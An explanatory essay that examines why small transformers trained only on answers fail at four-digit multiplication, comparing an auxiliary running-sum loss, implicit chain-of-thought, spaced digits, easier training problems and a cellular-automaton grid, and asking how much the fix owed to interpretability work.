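The paper doesn't give the value of λ, which matters because the two losses have very different scales. On this problem, readouts that always produced zero would have an auxiliary loss of about 720, while guessing a digit at random gives a next-token loss of only about 2.3. With a large λ, early training would go almost entirely toward learning the running sums.

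The squared error is also largest in the columns where the running sums vary most. For random four-digit numbers, columns 3 to 6 account for about 64% of the total variance, and column 7 for less than 0.1%. So the auxiliary loss acts mostly on the digits where standard training stalls.

The prediction error from the readouts also adjusts the network's own weights. This distinguishes them from the linear probes that the researchers used to find ĉ_k in the ICoT network, which left the network unchanged, although an article by the UChicago Data Science Institute describes the fix as training such probes. The readouts are also more constrained. Each probe had a separate vector for each column and could use the whole hidden state, while a readout uses one vector for all eight columns and receives the output of a single head. Each of the two heads therefore has to produce the full running sum by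 itself, on the same scale in every column.

### Where the gradient goes

With eight columns and two heads, the derivative of the auxiliary loss with respect to one prediction is (z_k^h − ĉ_k) / 8. In column 3 of the example, the first head predicts 45 instead of 49, so the derivative is −0.5 and training pushes the prediction up.

That push travels backward through the head. Write α_t for the share of attention that the head gives to position t, and u_t for the number that the readout would produce from position t alone. The prediction is then a weighted average:

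z = sum of α_t · u_t

Raising u_t changes z at the rate α_t. Raising the raw attention score of position t, from which the head computes α_t, changes z at the rate α_t · (u_t − z). So when a prediction is too low, training increases the values stored at positions the head already attends to. It also shifts attention toward positions whose values are above the current prediction.

The stored values come from the first layer, so the gradient continues into that layer's MLP, its four heads and the digit embeddings. An error in column 3 can therefore change which digits the first layer collects at b_2, several positions earlier. This feedback is useful from the start of training because, for random four-digit numbers, each operand digit alone accounts for between 7% and 14% of the variance of ĉ_3. A weighted sum of all eight digits, without any multiplication, accounts for about 86%.

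The auxiliary gradient does not reach the final MLP, which comes after the heads, or the two second-layer heads without readouts. The final MLP has to learn from the next-token loss alone how to turn a running sum into its last digit. This task is much smaller than the one standard training fails at. Column 3 has 81 million combinations of operand digits but at most 351 possible running sums. With 80,800 training problems, each sum appears about 230 times per epoch on average, although the highest ones are rare. Once ĉ_3 is available, the MLP could almost learn the last digit of ĉ_3 as a lookup table.

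### Why a linear readout can work

An attention head can only average what it retrieves, and the readout can only scale and add the components of the head's output. These operations suit the running sum, which is a weighted sum of partial products rounded down to a whole number. In column 3, four products have a weight of 1, three have 0.1, two have 0.01 and one has 0.001, so the weights add up to 4.321.

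Attention shares must add up to 1, so a head would use these weights divided by their sum, 4.321. Each product from column 3 would get about 23% of the attention, each product from column 2 about 2.3%, and so on. For 8331 × 5015, the weighted average is 11.563, and a readout that multiplies by 4.321 recovers 49.965. This assumes, for simplicity, that each product sits at its own position.

The shared readout vector complicates this slightly because it would still multiply by 4.321 in column 0, which has only one product, with a weight of 1. The head could compensate by giving that product 23% of its attention and the remaining 77% to a position that contributes nothing, such as a separator symbol.

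A probe could subtract about a half from this sum, and the average squared error would then be only about 0.08. A head could therefore almost eliminate the auxiliary loss and leave the final rounding to the MLP.

A linear readout would be far less suitable for the answer digit c_k. Running sums of 49 and 50 differ by only 1, but their last digits are 9 and 0, so no weighted sum of products tracks c_k the way one can track the running sum.

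### The result and the order of learning

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* reports "perfect accuracy" with the auxiliary loss in its introduction, but the main text and the university's page give 99%. On a test set of 1,000 problems, that would mean about ten wrong products. The appendix describes the training of the ICoT and standard networks but gives no separate details for the auxiliary-loss run, such as its length or the number of random seeds. Results from other training with intermediate targets have depended on the seed, as in the parity runs of He and colleagues.

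The network learns c_0, c_1 and c_7 first, as it does under standard training. It then works inward through c_2, c_3, c_4 and c_6, and learns c_5 last, plausibly because progress from the two ends meets there.

The auxiliary loss may also have changed the order in which the model learns the digits. In the six-layer network of Satariyan and colleagues, which has no auxiliary loss and writes the leading digit first, c_3 and c_4 are the last digits to converge. Among the columns that standard training fails to learn, these two have the largest squared error, which could explain why the model learns them before c_5 with the auxiliary loss.

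### A similar attention tree with one extra pattern

Bai, Pres and colleagues again examined attention maps to compare this network with the ICoT network. First-layer heads attend to pairs of operand digits, much as they do in the ICoT network. They conclude that the two mechanisms are similar but not necessarily identical.

Head 2 in the second layer behaves differently, attending to all the operand digits up to index k at once when the network predicts c_k. For c_2, these are a_0, a_1, a_2, b_0, b_1 and b_2.

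This head's contribution is uncertain. The first number's digits come before the second number in the text, so their positions cannot hold any product of the two, and attention to them can bring in only information about the first number. But the positions of the second number's digits may already hold products from the first layer.

The wide pattern would make sense as a rough estimate, since a head can reduce the squared error by collecting all of these digits even before the network can multiply them. The tree of digit pairs could then supply the exact products. The paper doesn't specify which two heads have readouts, so it isn't clear whether head 2 was trained on the running sum directly. Switching this head off in the finished network would show how much the answers depend on it, but the paper doesn't report that test, the swap test or the digit geometry for this network.

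### Supervision without written steps

The method supervises the calculation as well as the answer, because someone has to work out the correct intermediate result for every column of every training problem. The paper describes it as working "without any supervision from chain-of-thought", which is accurate in that the training text contains no steps.

The auxiliary loss needs less supervision than ICoT. In ICoT, each problem starts with 46 tokens of written steps, and the network predicts a total of 156 step tokens per problem before all the steps are removed. The steps also lengthen each text in the first epoch from 24 tokens to about 70. The auxiliary loss adds eight target numbers to each problem and two small vectors to the network, and the vectors aren't needed after training. It also has no stages, so it avoids the abrupt rises in loss that can make ICoT collapse when tokens are removed.

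The auxiliary loss specifies which quantity the network should compute, in which layer, at which position and in what form. In this respect it gives more help than ICoT's written steps, which the network is free to reorganize.

The target also contains the answer digit. In column 3 of the example, 49 consists of the carry 4 and the answer digit 9. The next-token loss already trains the network on the 9, so the new label effectively adds only the 4. The squared error also depends mostly on the tens. A readout that got the tens of ĉ_3 right and always guessed 4.5 for the last digit would remove more than 99% of the variance. Repeating the answer digit is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the method works.

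Bai, Pres and colleagues call the loss an inductive bias, which usually means a preference for certain solutions built into a network or its training. The eight extra labels per problem are arguably closer to additional training data. The researchers acknowledge that this loss applies only to multiplication and leave more general versions to future work. The same approach needs a known intermediate quantity with a correct value for every training example, and many tasks don't have one.

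### Comparisons that are missing

The loss's success shows that a two-layer network can learn multiplication when given a suitable intermediate target. The paper reports only one version, so it's unclear which property of that target matters. Testing several small variations would help to identify it.

| Untested change | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Predict the column sum s_k instead of ĉ_k | Whether collecting the column's own digit pairs is enough without the carry |
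| Predict only the incoming carry r_(k−1) | Whether the contribution of the lower columns is the missing part |
| Use running sums from a different, randomly chosen problem | Whether any extra loss helps, regardless of its content |
| Replace each possible running sum with a fixed random number | Whether the network needs targets in which nearby values have similar meanings |
| Attach the readouts to the first layer or the final hidden state | Whether the location matters |
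| Attach one readout to the combined output of all heads | Whether each head has to form the full sum by itself |

The first comparison would be particularly informative. The column sum s_3 already depends on all eight operand digits, and a network can often infer the carry from the neighboring column sums and the digits it has written. If s_k worked as well as ĉ_k, the main obstacle would be collecting and multiplying the right pairs of digits, and the chain of carries would matter less.

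*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives indirect evidence about the choice of target. Small models in the study learned to write out the parts of a product before adding them. In a printed example for 983 × 43, the model gets all six parts right, from 36,000 down to 9, but gives their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Models trained this way got no multi-digit products right under strict scoring. Teaching a network the individual products may therefore not be enough, which favors a target that includes their sum. The comparison with a network's internal states is loose, though, because these models wrote the sum in one step with no help for the carries.

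Satariyan and colleagues tested whether their network uses the carry by copying hidden states between problems with matching column sums but different carries. In column 3, copying the state after the fifth of six layers, at the position that predicts the digit, changed the answer to match the other problem's carry in up to 84% of cases. Because both problems have the same column sum s_3, changing the carry also changes the running sum ĉ_3 by the same amount. They point out that the test therefore doesn't show which of the two the network stores, so it gives no reason to prefer ĉ_k over the carry as a training target.

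The paper also doesn't report results for other values of λ, longer numbers or pretrained models. Pretrained models would be interesting to test because their tokens may contain several digits, so there would no longer be one position per column to attach the target to.

### Supervising reasoning inside a network

Language models were already being trained on intermediate results before this work. This method, called process supervision, gives the model feedback on each step of a solution, not only on the final answer. Bai, Pres and colleagues describe ICoT as a form of process supervision for hidden states. The description fits their auxiliary loss even better, because that loss directly supervises an intermediate value inside the network.

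In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (June 2026), Chen, Leong and colleagues compared several ways to supervise models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. They trained GPT-2 on about 386,000 school math problems with worked steps. The model got 43.1% right with written reasoning and 18.7% with neither written steps nor vectors. The next table gives the results with internal vectors. In the right-hand column, the vectors gradually replace the written steps, starting with the first, while the model continues to predict the remaining steps.

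| Extra target for each vector | Training on answers only | Gradual replacement of written steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 31.2% |
| Average embedding of the words in the step (squared error) | 13.1% | 23.2% |
| The text of the step, through a decoder | 18.2% | 34.9% |

Without the written steps, the vectors brought no benefit. The gradient from the final answer was concentrated on the first vector and weak at the others. Resetting the optimizer at each stage also mattered, as Deng, Choi and Shieber had found for ICoT. Gradual replacement reached 31.2% with resets and 24.7% without them.

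The multiplication fix adds a squared error to training on answers only, as did the combination that did worst in the table, but its target is very different. An average of word embeddings loses the order of the words, and even when Chen and colleagues gave a model the exact averages for all steps, it reached only 41.2%. The running sum keeps everything the network needs for c_k. Their squared error also constrains every component of a vector, while the readout constrains only one direction of a head's output. In this sense the readout is closer to their decoder, which only requires that the step can be recovered.

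However, the decoder didn't help without gradual replacement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then stores enough information in each vector for the decoder to succeed, but computes the answer without using the vectors. The multiplication network could do the same, but this is less likely because ĉ_k forms at the position where the network needs it, and only one MLP separates it from the prediction. The jump in accuracy from 1% to 99% also shows that the auxiliary loss changes something the answer depends on, which could be either the running sum or the digit pairs that the network collected to compute it. Removing the readout direction from the two heads after training would help distinguish these possibilities.

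Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use a decoder of this kind to stabilize training. They report in *SIM-CoT* that training often collapses as the number of internal reasoning tokens grows, and their method supervises the individual steps. The multiplication loss was probably easier to get working because it needs no sequence of internal tokens.

Other multiplication researchers have discussed the 2025 study but have not so far built on its loss. Satariyan and colleagues cite the study but train their network on answers alone. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, describes both the loss and ICoT as partial corrections that leave the digits in an unsuitable one-dimensional layout, but does not test the loss in another layout or on longer numbers.

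## Other ways to make the task learnable, and what they say about the cause

The auxiliary loss gives the network a new target. Other researchers have kept the ordinary next-token loss on the answer and changed the format of the text or the choice of training problems, and one has replaced the transformer with a different layout. Their results help narrow down what Bai, Pres and colleagues could mean by a failure to learn long-range dependencies. The literal reading is that the digits that matter are too far apart in the text. A looser reading is that the network has to combine too many digits, however far apart they are, before its predictions improve. The strongest reading is that the dependency is a property of multiplication itself, whatever kind of network does the multiplying.

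### A space between the digits

In October 2026, Satariyan and colleagues reported that putting a space between neighboring digits raised a six-layer transformer from 1% to 89% on four-digit products. In their spaced format, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 reads

8 3 3 1 * 5 0 1 5 = 4 1 7 7 9 9 6 5

and the compact format is the same text without the spaces. Each space is a token of its own. The network has four heads per layer and 4.8 million weights outside its embeddings. It trains on a million problems with their answers and never sees an intermediate step or a target for one. (With written steps in the text, it reached 100% within 13,000 training steps.)

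The 89% comes from the best of three random seeds, and the other two reached 80% and 78%. The researchers trained the compact version only once, so an unlucky seed could have exaggerated the contrast. But it probably doesn't account for the whole contrast, because the compact run lasted twice as long, and both of the 2025 networks that trained without steps also got about 1% on text without spaces.

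Satariyan and colleagues chose the training problems so that every possible number of carries, from none to seven, was well represented. When random four-digit numbers are multiplied, about six of the seven columns that can receive a carry do receive one on average, so problems with few carries are rare, not problems with many, as they claimed. Their selection must therefore mostly have added problems with few carries, such as 1021 × 1022, which means the network saw more easy problems than the 2025 networks did. If the compact version trained on the same mixture, as the paper implies, the extra easy problems can't fully explain the network's success.

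This result is evidence against distance as the cause, because the spaces move the digits farther apart. In the compact text, the units digit of the first number is 10 tokens from the position that predicts c_3. In the spaced text it is 21 tokens away, but the network still learns c_3. Training on answers with a next-token loss also can't be the whole cause, since the network trained on spaced text had no other training signal.

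### Why the middle digits still come last

The spaced network learned its answer digits from the outside in, starting with c_0 and c_7, then c_1 and c_6, then c_2 and c_5, and finally c_3 and c_4. The order was the same for all three seeds.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on sensitivity instead of distance. They work with binary numbers and measure how many input bits would each change a given output bit if flipped. For parity, every input bit would. Earlier theory had shown that transformers can represent functions this sensitive on long inputs only at very sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and training rarely finds these. In a product, the middle bits are the most sensitive. When Amiri and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply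 12-digit binary numbers, it predicted the ends of the answer exactly and made its errors in the middle.

For decimal numbers, this measure is the number of operand digits that, if changed on their own, would change a given answer digit. The next table gives rough averages for random four-digit numbers, worked out from the arithmetic.

| Answer digit | Operand digits it depends on | Average number that change it | Order in the spaced network | Standard training in 2025 |
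|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_0 | 2 | 1.6 | first | learned early |
| c_7 | 8 | 2.1 | first | learned early |
| c_1 | 4 | 3.4 | second | learned early |
| c_6 | 8 | 4.0 | second | never learned |
| c_2 | 6 | 5.2 | third | learned later |
| c_5 | 8 | 5.7 | third | never learned |
| c_3 | 8 | 7.0 | last | never learned |
| c_4 | 8 | 7.1 | last | never learned |

The number of input digits that usually affect an answer digit is a better guide to its difficulty than the number that can affect it. Counting every digit that can affect the answer digit makes c_7 as hard as c_3, but c_7 was near the easy end for both networks, as the count of digits that usually matter predicts. That count also matches the spaced network's full order of difficulty. It fits the 2025 network less well, because that network learned c_2 but not c_6, even though c_6 is less sensitive to the input digits.

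Sensitivity can't be the full cause either. The spaces raise accuracy from 1% to 89%, but they don't change the function the network has to learn, so every number in the third column stays the same. Sensitivity predicts which digits are hardest, but something else determines whether the network learns them.

Amiri and colleagues don't settle that question. They prove that the number of written steps a transformer needs to compute the middle bit of a product grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, and they construct a method that needs only slightly more. But their proof assumes hard attention, where each head reads one position, and it concerns numbers of growing length. At a fixed four digits, the ICoT network multiplies without written steps, so they aren't necessary there.

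### What the spaces might provide

In the compact format, the position that holds c_4 also has to predict c_3, so the same hidden state must represent c_4 for later positions while computing c_3. In the spaced format, the position before c_3 holds a space. Satariyan and colleagues call this position the prediction slot and suggest that spaces help because the slot only has to predict c_3.

They name two other possibilities, extra positions for computation and better alignment of the columns. Spaces nearly double the length of the text, and each added position gives the network another place to store information. The ICoT network stored pairs of digits at the positions of the second number and the first answer digits, so a network with nearly twice as many positions might learn this kind of storage more easily.

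Experiments suggest that filler tokens, which carry no content, help somewhat. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots between question and answer raised DeepSeek V3's score on two-fact addition from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question made no difference. These are large pretrained models, so the small gains are little evidence of what a network can learn when it trains with the extra positions from the start. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with dots in place of the written steps, and the dots helped much less than real steps did. They also prove that under hard attention, the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

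Satariyan and colleagues note that testing spaces only in the answer, or only in the factors, would separate these explanations. If spaces in the answer alone gave the full benefit, the free prediction slot would be the more likely reason. Spaces in the factors come before the network has processed the whole problem, but they could still help it store digit pairs. Nobody has yet combined spaces with the units-first order either, which would show whether their benefits add together.

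### The carry as an angle on a ring

Satariyan and colleagues also looked for the carry in the prediction slots of the successful network. For column 3, they plotted the hidden states after the fourth layer using a diffusion map, a method for finding curved structure in a set of points. The states form a ring, and each problem's position on it follows the carry into the column, from 0 to 30. After the last layer, the states no longer follow this order and instead group by answer digit.

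In problems without carries, the states of each column cover only a short arc of the ring, while in problems where all seven columns receive a carry, such as 5176 × 9739, they cover nearly all of it. The encoding is the same in both groups, but the second group contains a wider range of carries.

To find out whether the network uses this state, they copied it from one problem into another and checked whether the answer changed to match the new carry. A hidden state from another problem may differ in more than the carry, so they paired problems with the same column sum, or the closest available. The sums matched exactly in 90% to 96% of cases.

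Suppose the column sum s_3 is 48 in both problems, but the incoming carry is 10 in the target and 5 in the source. The target's running sum is 58, so its digit is 8. If the copied state includes the source's carry, the running sum becomes 53 and the digit should change to 3. If the network doesn't use the copied state, the digit should stay 8. The test is nearly useless without matching. When the researchers copied in an average state from the source group in column 4, the digit followed the source carry only about 10% of the time, compared with 85% to 95% for matched pairs.

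For column 3, copying the state at the prediction slot after the third layer produced the digit implied by the source carry in 46% of cases. This rose to 67% after the fourth layer and 84% after the fifth. From the third layer on, copying the state at any other position had little effect. A second test covered several differences between the carries. Averaged over two seeds, the digit changed by exactly the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

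The route is less direct in columns 4 to 6, where copying the state at a column's own slot transferred the carry only partly. For column 4, copying at its own slot had no effect until after the fifth layer, and then worked in only 15% of cases. Copying at the slot for column 5 worked in 36% to 39% of cases after the third and fourth layers. This makes sense because the text starts with the leading digit, so the network predicts c_5 before c_4. The carry into column 5 depends on the carry into column 4, so the network needs the column 4 carry at the slot for column 5 first. It then seems to pass that carry on to the slot for column 4. It is unknown which attention heads do this.

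Because the column sums match, the test can't show whether the state holds the incoming carry or the running sum ĉ_k, as Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge. A source problem with a different column sum would distinguish the two. If the source had a column sum of 41 and a carry of 5, its running sum would be 46. Copying its state into the target above should produce the digit 3 if the state holds only the carry (48 + 5 = 53), and 6 if it holds the running sum. The ring, which comes from a single plot of a single seed, suggests that the state holds the carry, at least after the fourth layer, because column sums differ between the plotted problems and would blur the order if the states held only the running sums.

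The ambiguity matters little for the 2025 diagnosis, because the carry and the running sum both depend on all the lower columns. Either way, the spaced network computes a long-range quantity of the kind that linear probes found in the ICoT network, and an intervention on the spaced network shows that its answer depends on that quantity. The experiment contradicts the claim that gradient descent with a next-token loss doesn't lead transformers to such quantities, since in this format it did so with all three seeds.

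### Errors of exactly one

Most of the spaced network's remaining errors are in c_3 and c_4, and they are almost always off by 1. Satariyan and colleagues give two possible reasons. A carry that is wrong by one shifts the digit by one. Also, because the network represents digits on a circle in order of value, a small error in the angle produces a neighboring digit.

The column arithmetic suggests that the carry is the more likely source of the errors. When the network writes the leading digit first, it has no lower digits to help it determine the carry, so it has to compute the weighted sum of the lower columns and round it down correctly. If that sum is near a whole number, a small inaccuracy can make the carry off by 1. Errors from the carry should therefore cluster in problems where the sum is close to a whole number, while errors from the digit circle would not be expected to cluster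 there. Bolton and colleagues tested Qwen for this pattern and did not find it, but the test would be more informative here because this network was trained only on multiplication.

### Easier problems in the training data

The spaced network's training set contained extra easy problems. Two earlier studies suggest that such problems can do much of what written steps do.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, began with five-digit numbers multiplied by a single digit. They sorted the training problems by what each answer digit requires: a product alone, a carry from the column to its right, or a carry that leads to a further carry. A one-layer transformer learned these types in roughly that order. Long runs of carries, as in 47,134 × 9 = 424,206, were the hardest for it. With three attention heads, it got 89.8% of products right when it wrote the leading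 digit first and 99.3% when it wrote the units digit first. In the units-first order, one head attended mainly to answer digits already written.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, tested this division of labor by replacing the output of one head at a time with its average. For each kind of subtask, one head mattered far more than the other two. On the basic products, replacing the output of the most important head raised the average loss from nearly 0 to 5.6, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it to at most 0.6.

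The same one-layer design failed when both numbers had several digits. In the 2024 study, Qiu and colleagues varied which digits of the second number could be nonzero, apparently training a new network for each pattern. The next table gives the results for answers written with the units digit first, where d stands for a digit that can take any value.

| Second number | Answer digits where rows overlap | Accuracy on those digits | Accuracy on the other digits | Whole product |
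|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000d | none | (none) | 99.8% or more | 99.3% |
| d000d | c_4 and c_5 | 34% and 43% | 96% or more | 22.0% |
| 000dd | c_1 to c_5 | 20% to 41% | 99.9% or more | 8.1% |
| ddddd | c_1 to c_8 | 10% to 36% | 99.5% or more | 0% |

Rows overlap in a column when more than one digit of the second number contributes to it. In the pattern d000d, the two nonzero digits are as far apart as possible, but the network fails only in the two columns where their rows overlap. When the two digits are neighbors, their rows overlap in more columns, and the network fails in more columns. So the difficulty depends on how many products the network has to add, not on how far apart the digits are.

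This experiment can't show why training fails, because one layer may be too few. Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so a one-layer network can't form products and then add them.

Qiu and colleagues then tried three remedies on five-digit by five-digit products: writing the units digit first, adding layers, and including more easy problems, where only one digit of the second number is nonzero.

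| Changes to the one-layer network | Five-digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| units first | 0% |
| more easy problems | 0% |
| more layers | 1.6% |
| more layers, units first | 8.7% |
| more layers, more easy problems | 64.9% |
| all three | 99.9% |

The comparison closest to the 2025 experiment uses a deeper network that writes the units first. Trained on hard problems alone, it mostly fails, with 8.7% accuracy, as the 12-layer network of Bai, Pres and colleagues did. With enough easy problems in the mixture, it reaches 99.9% without written steps or extra targets. Accuracy also fell, however, when too many easy problems left too few hard ones.

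A second set of results from 2024 varies the number of layers. With the units digit first, accuracy was 33.6% for two layers, 97.4% for four and 99.9% for twelve. These networks probably also trained on extra easy problems, because the eight-layer accuracy with the units digit last is 64.9%, the same as in the first set. If so, even a two-layer network can learn to get about a third of five-digit products right from answers alone.

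The 2026 paper by Qiu and colleagues is misleading about the effect of depth. It attributes 79.1% to additional layers alone and 99.9% to layers plus reversed answers, and doesn't list easy problems as a separate remedy. Both figures match those of the 2024 twelve-layer networks, so they seem to include the effect of the easy problems. The newer table alone suggests that depth solves the task, but the 1.6% in the older table contradicts this. The newer paper also includes a useful comparison with written steps, which brought a one-layer network to 80.2%, or 99.6% with the answer reversed.

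The successful runs used surprisingly little training. The 2024 paper reports 128,000 problems (2,000 steps of 64) and the 2026 paper reports 320,000, while the 2025 network that failed was trained on 4.8 million, counting repeats. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper reports several seeds for these runs, so a replication would be useful.

### Why easy problems could replace written steps

In the earlier example, 8331 × 5015, the column for c_3 adds four products: 1·5, 3·0, 3·1 and 8·5. In the easy problem 8331 × 5, only 8·5 remains in that column, plus a small carry. In 8331 × 10 only 3·1 remains, and in 8331 × 5000 only 1·5. The network can learn one product at a time from these problems, and each product it learns lowers the loss. On hard problems, learning one product barely lowers the loss, because a network that has learned only one of the four still can't predict the last digit of their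 sum.

This helps in the same way as an intermediate target, but through the ordinary answers. It also fits another result from 2024. Qiu and colleagues trained a network only on full five-digit problems and found that it did badly on single-digit multipliers too, so it had not learned even the basic products from the hard problems.

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner comparison in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*. They trained a 12-layer network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 problems with factors of one to five digits. The network always gave the product directly. They changed only the format, padding shorter numbers with zeros, writing the product's digits from the units up, or both.

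| Format | Four-digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 8% |
| product reversed | 28% |
| padded with zeros | 73% |
| padded and reversed | 100% |

Only about 12,000 of the 300,000 problems had two four-digit factors, compared with 80,800 in the 2025 experiment. When the researchers allowed factors of up to 15 digits, again with 300,000 problems, the padded and reversed format gave essentially perfect accuracy up to 12 digits and 84% at 15.

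Padding puts the hundreds digit of every number in the same place, so what the network learns about hundreds digits in easy problems applies unchanged to hard ones. But regular positions aren't enough without easy problems. All the numbers in the 2025 experiment have four digits in fixed positions, and standard training failed there at 12 layers too. The difference most likely comes from combining easy problems with a format that lets the network reuse what it learns from them. Longer training may also have contributed, since 300 passes over 300,000 problems come to 90 million, about 19 times as many as in 2025. But the network with unpadded numbers trained just as long and stayed at 28%.

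Shen and colleagues put spaces between digits only so that the tokenizer would turn each digit into a separate token. These spaces are unrelated to those used by Satariyan and colleagues. GPT-2's tokenizer normally merges a space with the digit after it, so the spaces give the network no extra positions.

One result is harder to explain. The compact six-layer network of Satariyan and colleagues got only 1%, even with extra problems that had few carries, whereas the eight-layer network of 2024 got 64.9% on longer numbers, also with the leading digit first. The kind of easy problem may explain the gap. A problem with few carries can still have four products in column 3, as long as they are small, while a multiplier with one nonzero digit leaves only one product there. The gap could also come from the two extra layers, or from chance, since the compact network's result is from a single run.

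These results support the explanation that the middle digits are hard because a network has to combine several products before its predictions improve. Training gets past this point once some of the problems reward the network for doing part of the calculation, and the 2025 training set had almost no such problems. None of the results support the explanation based on distance, or a general inability to learn from answers.

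### Multiplication on a grid

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency*, Wei argues against the strongest form of the long-range explanation, that multiplication is inherently a long-range task. Attention lets a transformer read any earlier position directly, so it seems odd to blame distance for its failure. Long multiplication on paper also involves only a few neighboring digits at a time. Wei concludes that the long-range dependency comes from combining a representation, such as a line of digits, with an architecture, such as a transformer with a fixed number of layers. He calls this combination a computational spacetime.

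He calls a property a mirage if it disappears in some other spacetime where the task also has a simpler rule and better generalization. Without the requirement of a simpler rule and better generalization, every long-range dependency would be a mirage, because any computation can run on a machine that reads only neighboring cells, such as a Turing machine.

For multiplication, Wei arranges the bit products of two n-bit numbers in a grid, with a_i·b_j in row i, column j, and adds n rows of zeros below to make room for the carries. Values outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left at each step until they reach the first column, in the row for their place value. Each cell in the first column divides its value by 2, keeps the remainder, and passes the quotient down as a carry. Each cell's next value therefore depends only on its current value and those of its immediate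 neighbors.

With two-bit numbers, 3 × 3 takes three steps. In binary both factors are 11, so all four partial products are 1.

| Step | First column, from the top | Second column, from the top |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

From the bottom up, the first column now reads 1001, which is 9.

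Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to carry out this step. It is a small network, with 321 weights, that updates every cell of a grid by the same learned rule. After 15 seconds of training on numbers of two to six bits, it multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits, where products have up to 2,467 decimal digits. At that length it was tested on 50 random pairs and took 4,106 steps. Training succeeded with all ten random seeds.

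Wei's result is convincing evidence that the multiplication procedure can be local, but much weaker evidence about why the transformers failed, because Wei's network gets help that they did not. The grid already contains all the partial products, arranged so that those of equal place value meet. The network therefore doesn't have to choose and multiply the right pairs of digits, which the ICoT network learned to do and the failing one did not. Binary also makes each product simple, since it is 1 only if both bits are 1. Another part of the input, cos(πv) for a cell with value v, directly shows whether v is even or odd, which the carry rule requires.

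Training also supplies every intermediate result. Wei runs the correct procedure for a random number of steps and trains the network to produce the next state of the grid. This supervises the network more closely than written steps or the auxiliary loss do, since the network never has to learn an intermediate quantity from the final answer.

Wei trained five other networks on the same grid in the same way: three versions of a small transformer, a Mamba model (which reads its input in sequence), and an MLP. According to the paper, all five predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to apply the step repeatedly, and their accuracy fell to zero on numbers longer than those in training. He attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that shift as the grid grows. They learned the step but could not keep it stable on larger grids, whereas the 2025 networks had no step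 to repeat and failed on their own training problems, at a fixed length.

The reported perfect single-step accuracy can't be correct for all five models. The MLP processes one cell at a time, so it has no information about the value that will move in from the next column. The transformer without position encodings has a similar problem, unless the paper omits some feature of its design that identifies neighboring cells. Their failure therefore isn't evidence of how well they suit the grid.

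Wei acknowledges that he tested only binary numbers. He expects decimal multiplication to need a larger set of cell values but to remain local. This follows from the column arithmetic, but the decimal rule might be harder for a network to learn.

His argument also shows that the range of a "long-range dependency" depends on the layout and on how many steps the network may take, though the dependency itself exists regardless of either. Changing 3333 × 3000 to 3334 × 3000 changes the leading digit of the product in any layout, and on Wei's grid this effect still has to travel the whole way, one cell per step. A two-layer transformer can't take that many steps, so it has to gather the information in a few large ones. The strongest reading is therefore wrong about range, but a narrower claim still holds, that a shallow transformer working on a line of digits has to combine many distant inputs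 at once and that standard training often doesn't teach it how.

A direct test would be to give the two-layer network the 16 partial products of a four-digit problem, sorted by column, and train it only on the answers. If it then learned the middle digits, the main obstacle would be finding and multiplying the right pairs of digits. If it still failed, adding the products and working out the carry would be hard enough on their own to stop it.

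## How much of the fix came from the reverse-engineering

Putting spaces between digits and using easier training problems both helped networks multiply, and neither remedy depended on detailed knowledge of how the network worked internally. Satariyan and colleagues looked for the carry only after their network had learned the task. Qiu and colleagues based their remedies on an analysis of subtasks and on methods that help human learners.

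Bai, Pres and colleagues present their auxiliary loss as a result of reverse-engineering the ICoT network. In their abstract, they introduce it after their findings about that network, to "further validate this understanding". If the loss did come from those findings, the researchers learned how to train a failing model by examining a working one, which is what many people hope to get from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

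*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to do something they would not have done otherwise. Applying this test to the auxiliary loss means asking whether anyone would have proposed it without examining the inside of either network.

### What went into the loss

The 2025 paper derives the running sum ĉ_k from arithmetic before it describes any experiment on a network. When it introduces the loss, it returns to that derivation and gives two reasons for using ĉ_k as the target, both facts about multiplication: each answer digit depends on every partial product up to its own column, and ĉ_k summarizes that dependence in a single number. The paper doesn't cite the probe, the attention maps or the digit geometry as a reason for any choice in the loss, although it may not present its ideas in the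 order they arose.

| Part of the loss | Source inside the ICoT network | Source outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The target ĉ_k | none | column arithmetic |
| One target at each position that predicts an answer digit | none | order of the text |
| Linear readout with squared error | the probe has the same form | a common way to predict a number |
| Readout from second-layer heads | the probe read the state just after these heads | the order in which a two-layer network can multiply and add |
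| Two heads instead of four | possibly the c_2 tree, which uses two second-layer heads | the paper gives no reason |

The probe could not have discovered ĉ_k, because a probe only tests for a quantity someone has already chosen. Bai, Pres and colleagues report no probes for the column sum or the carry, so their results don't favor ĉ_k over those. The probe did show that a successful two-layer network holds something close to ĉ_k in a linearly readable form just before the last MLP.

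Someone who had worked through the weighted-sum formula might have attached the readout in the same place, since a two-layer network has few other places to add up products. But this is easier to see after reading the paper, and a researcher without the probe might just as well have attached the readout to the final hidden state.

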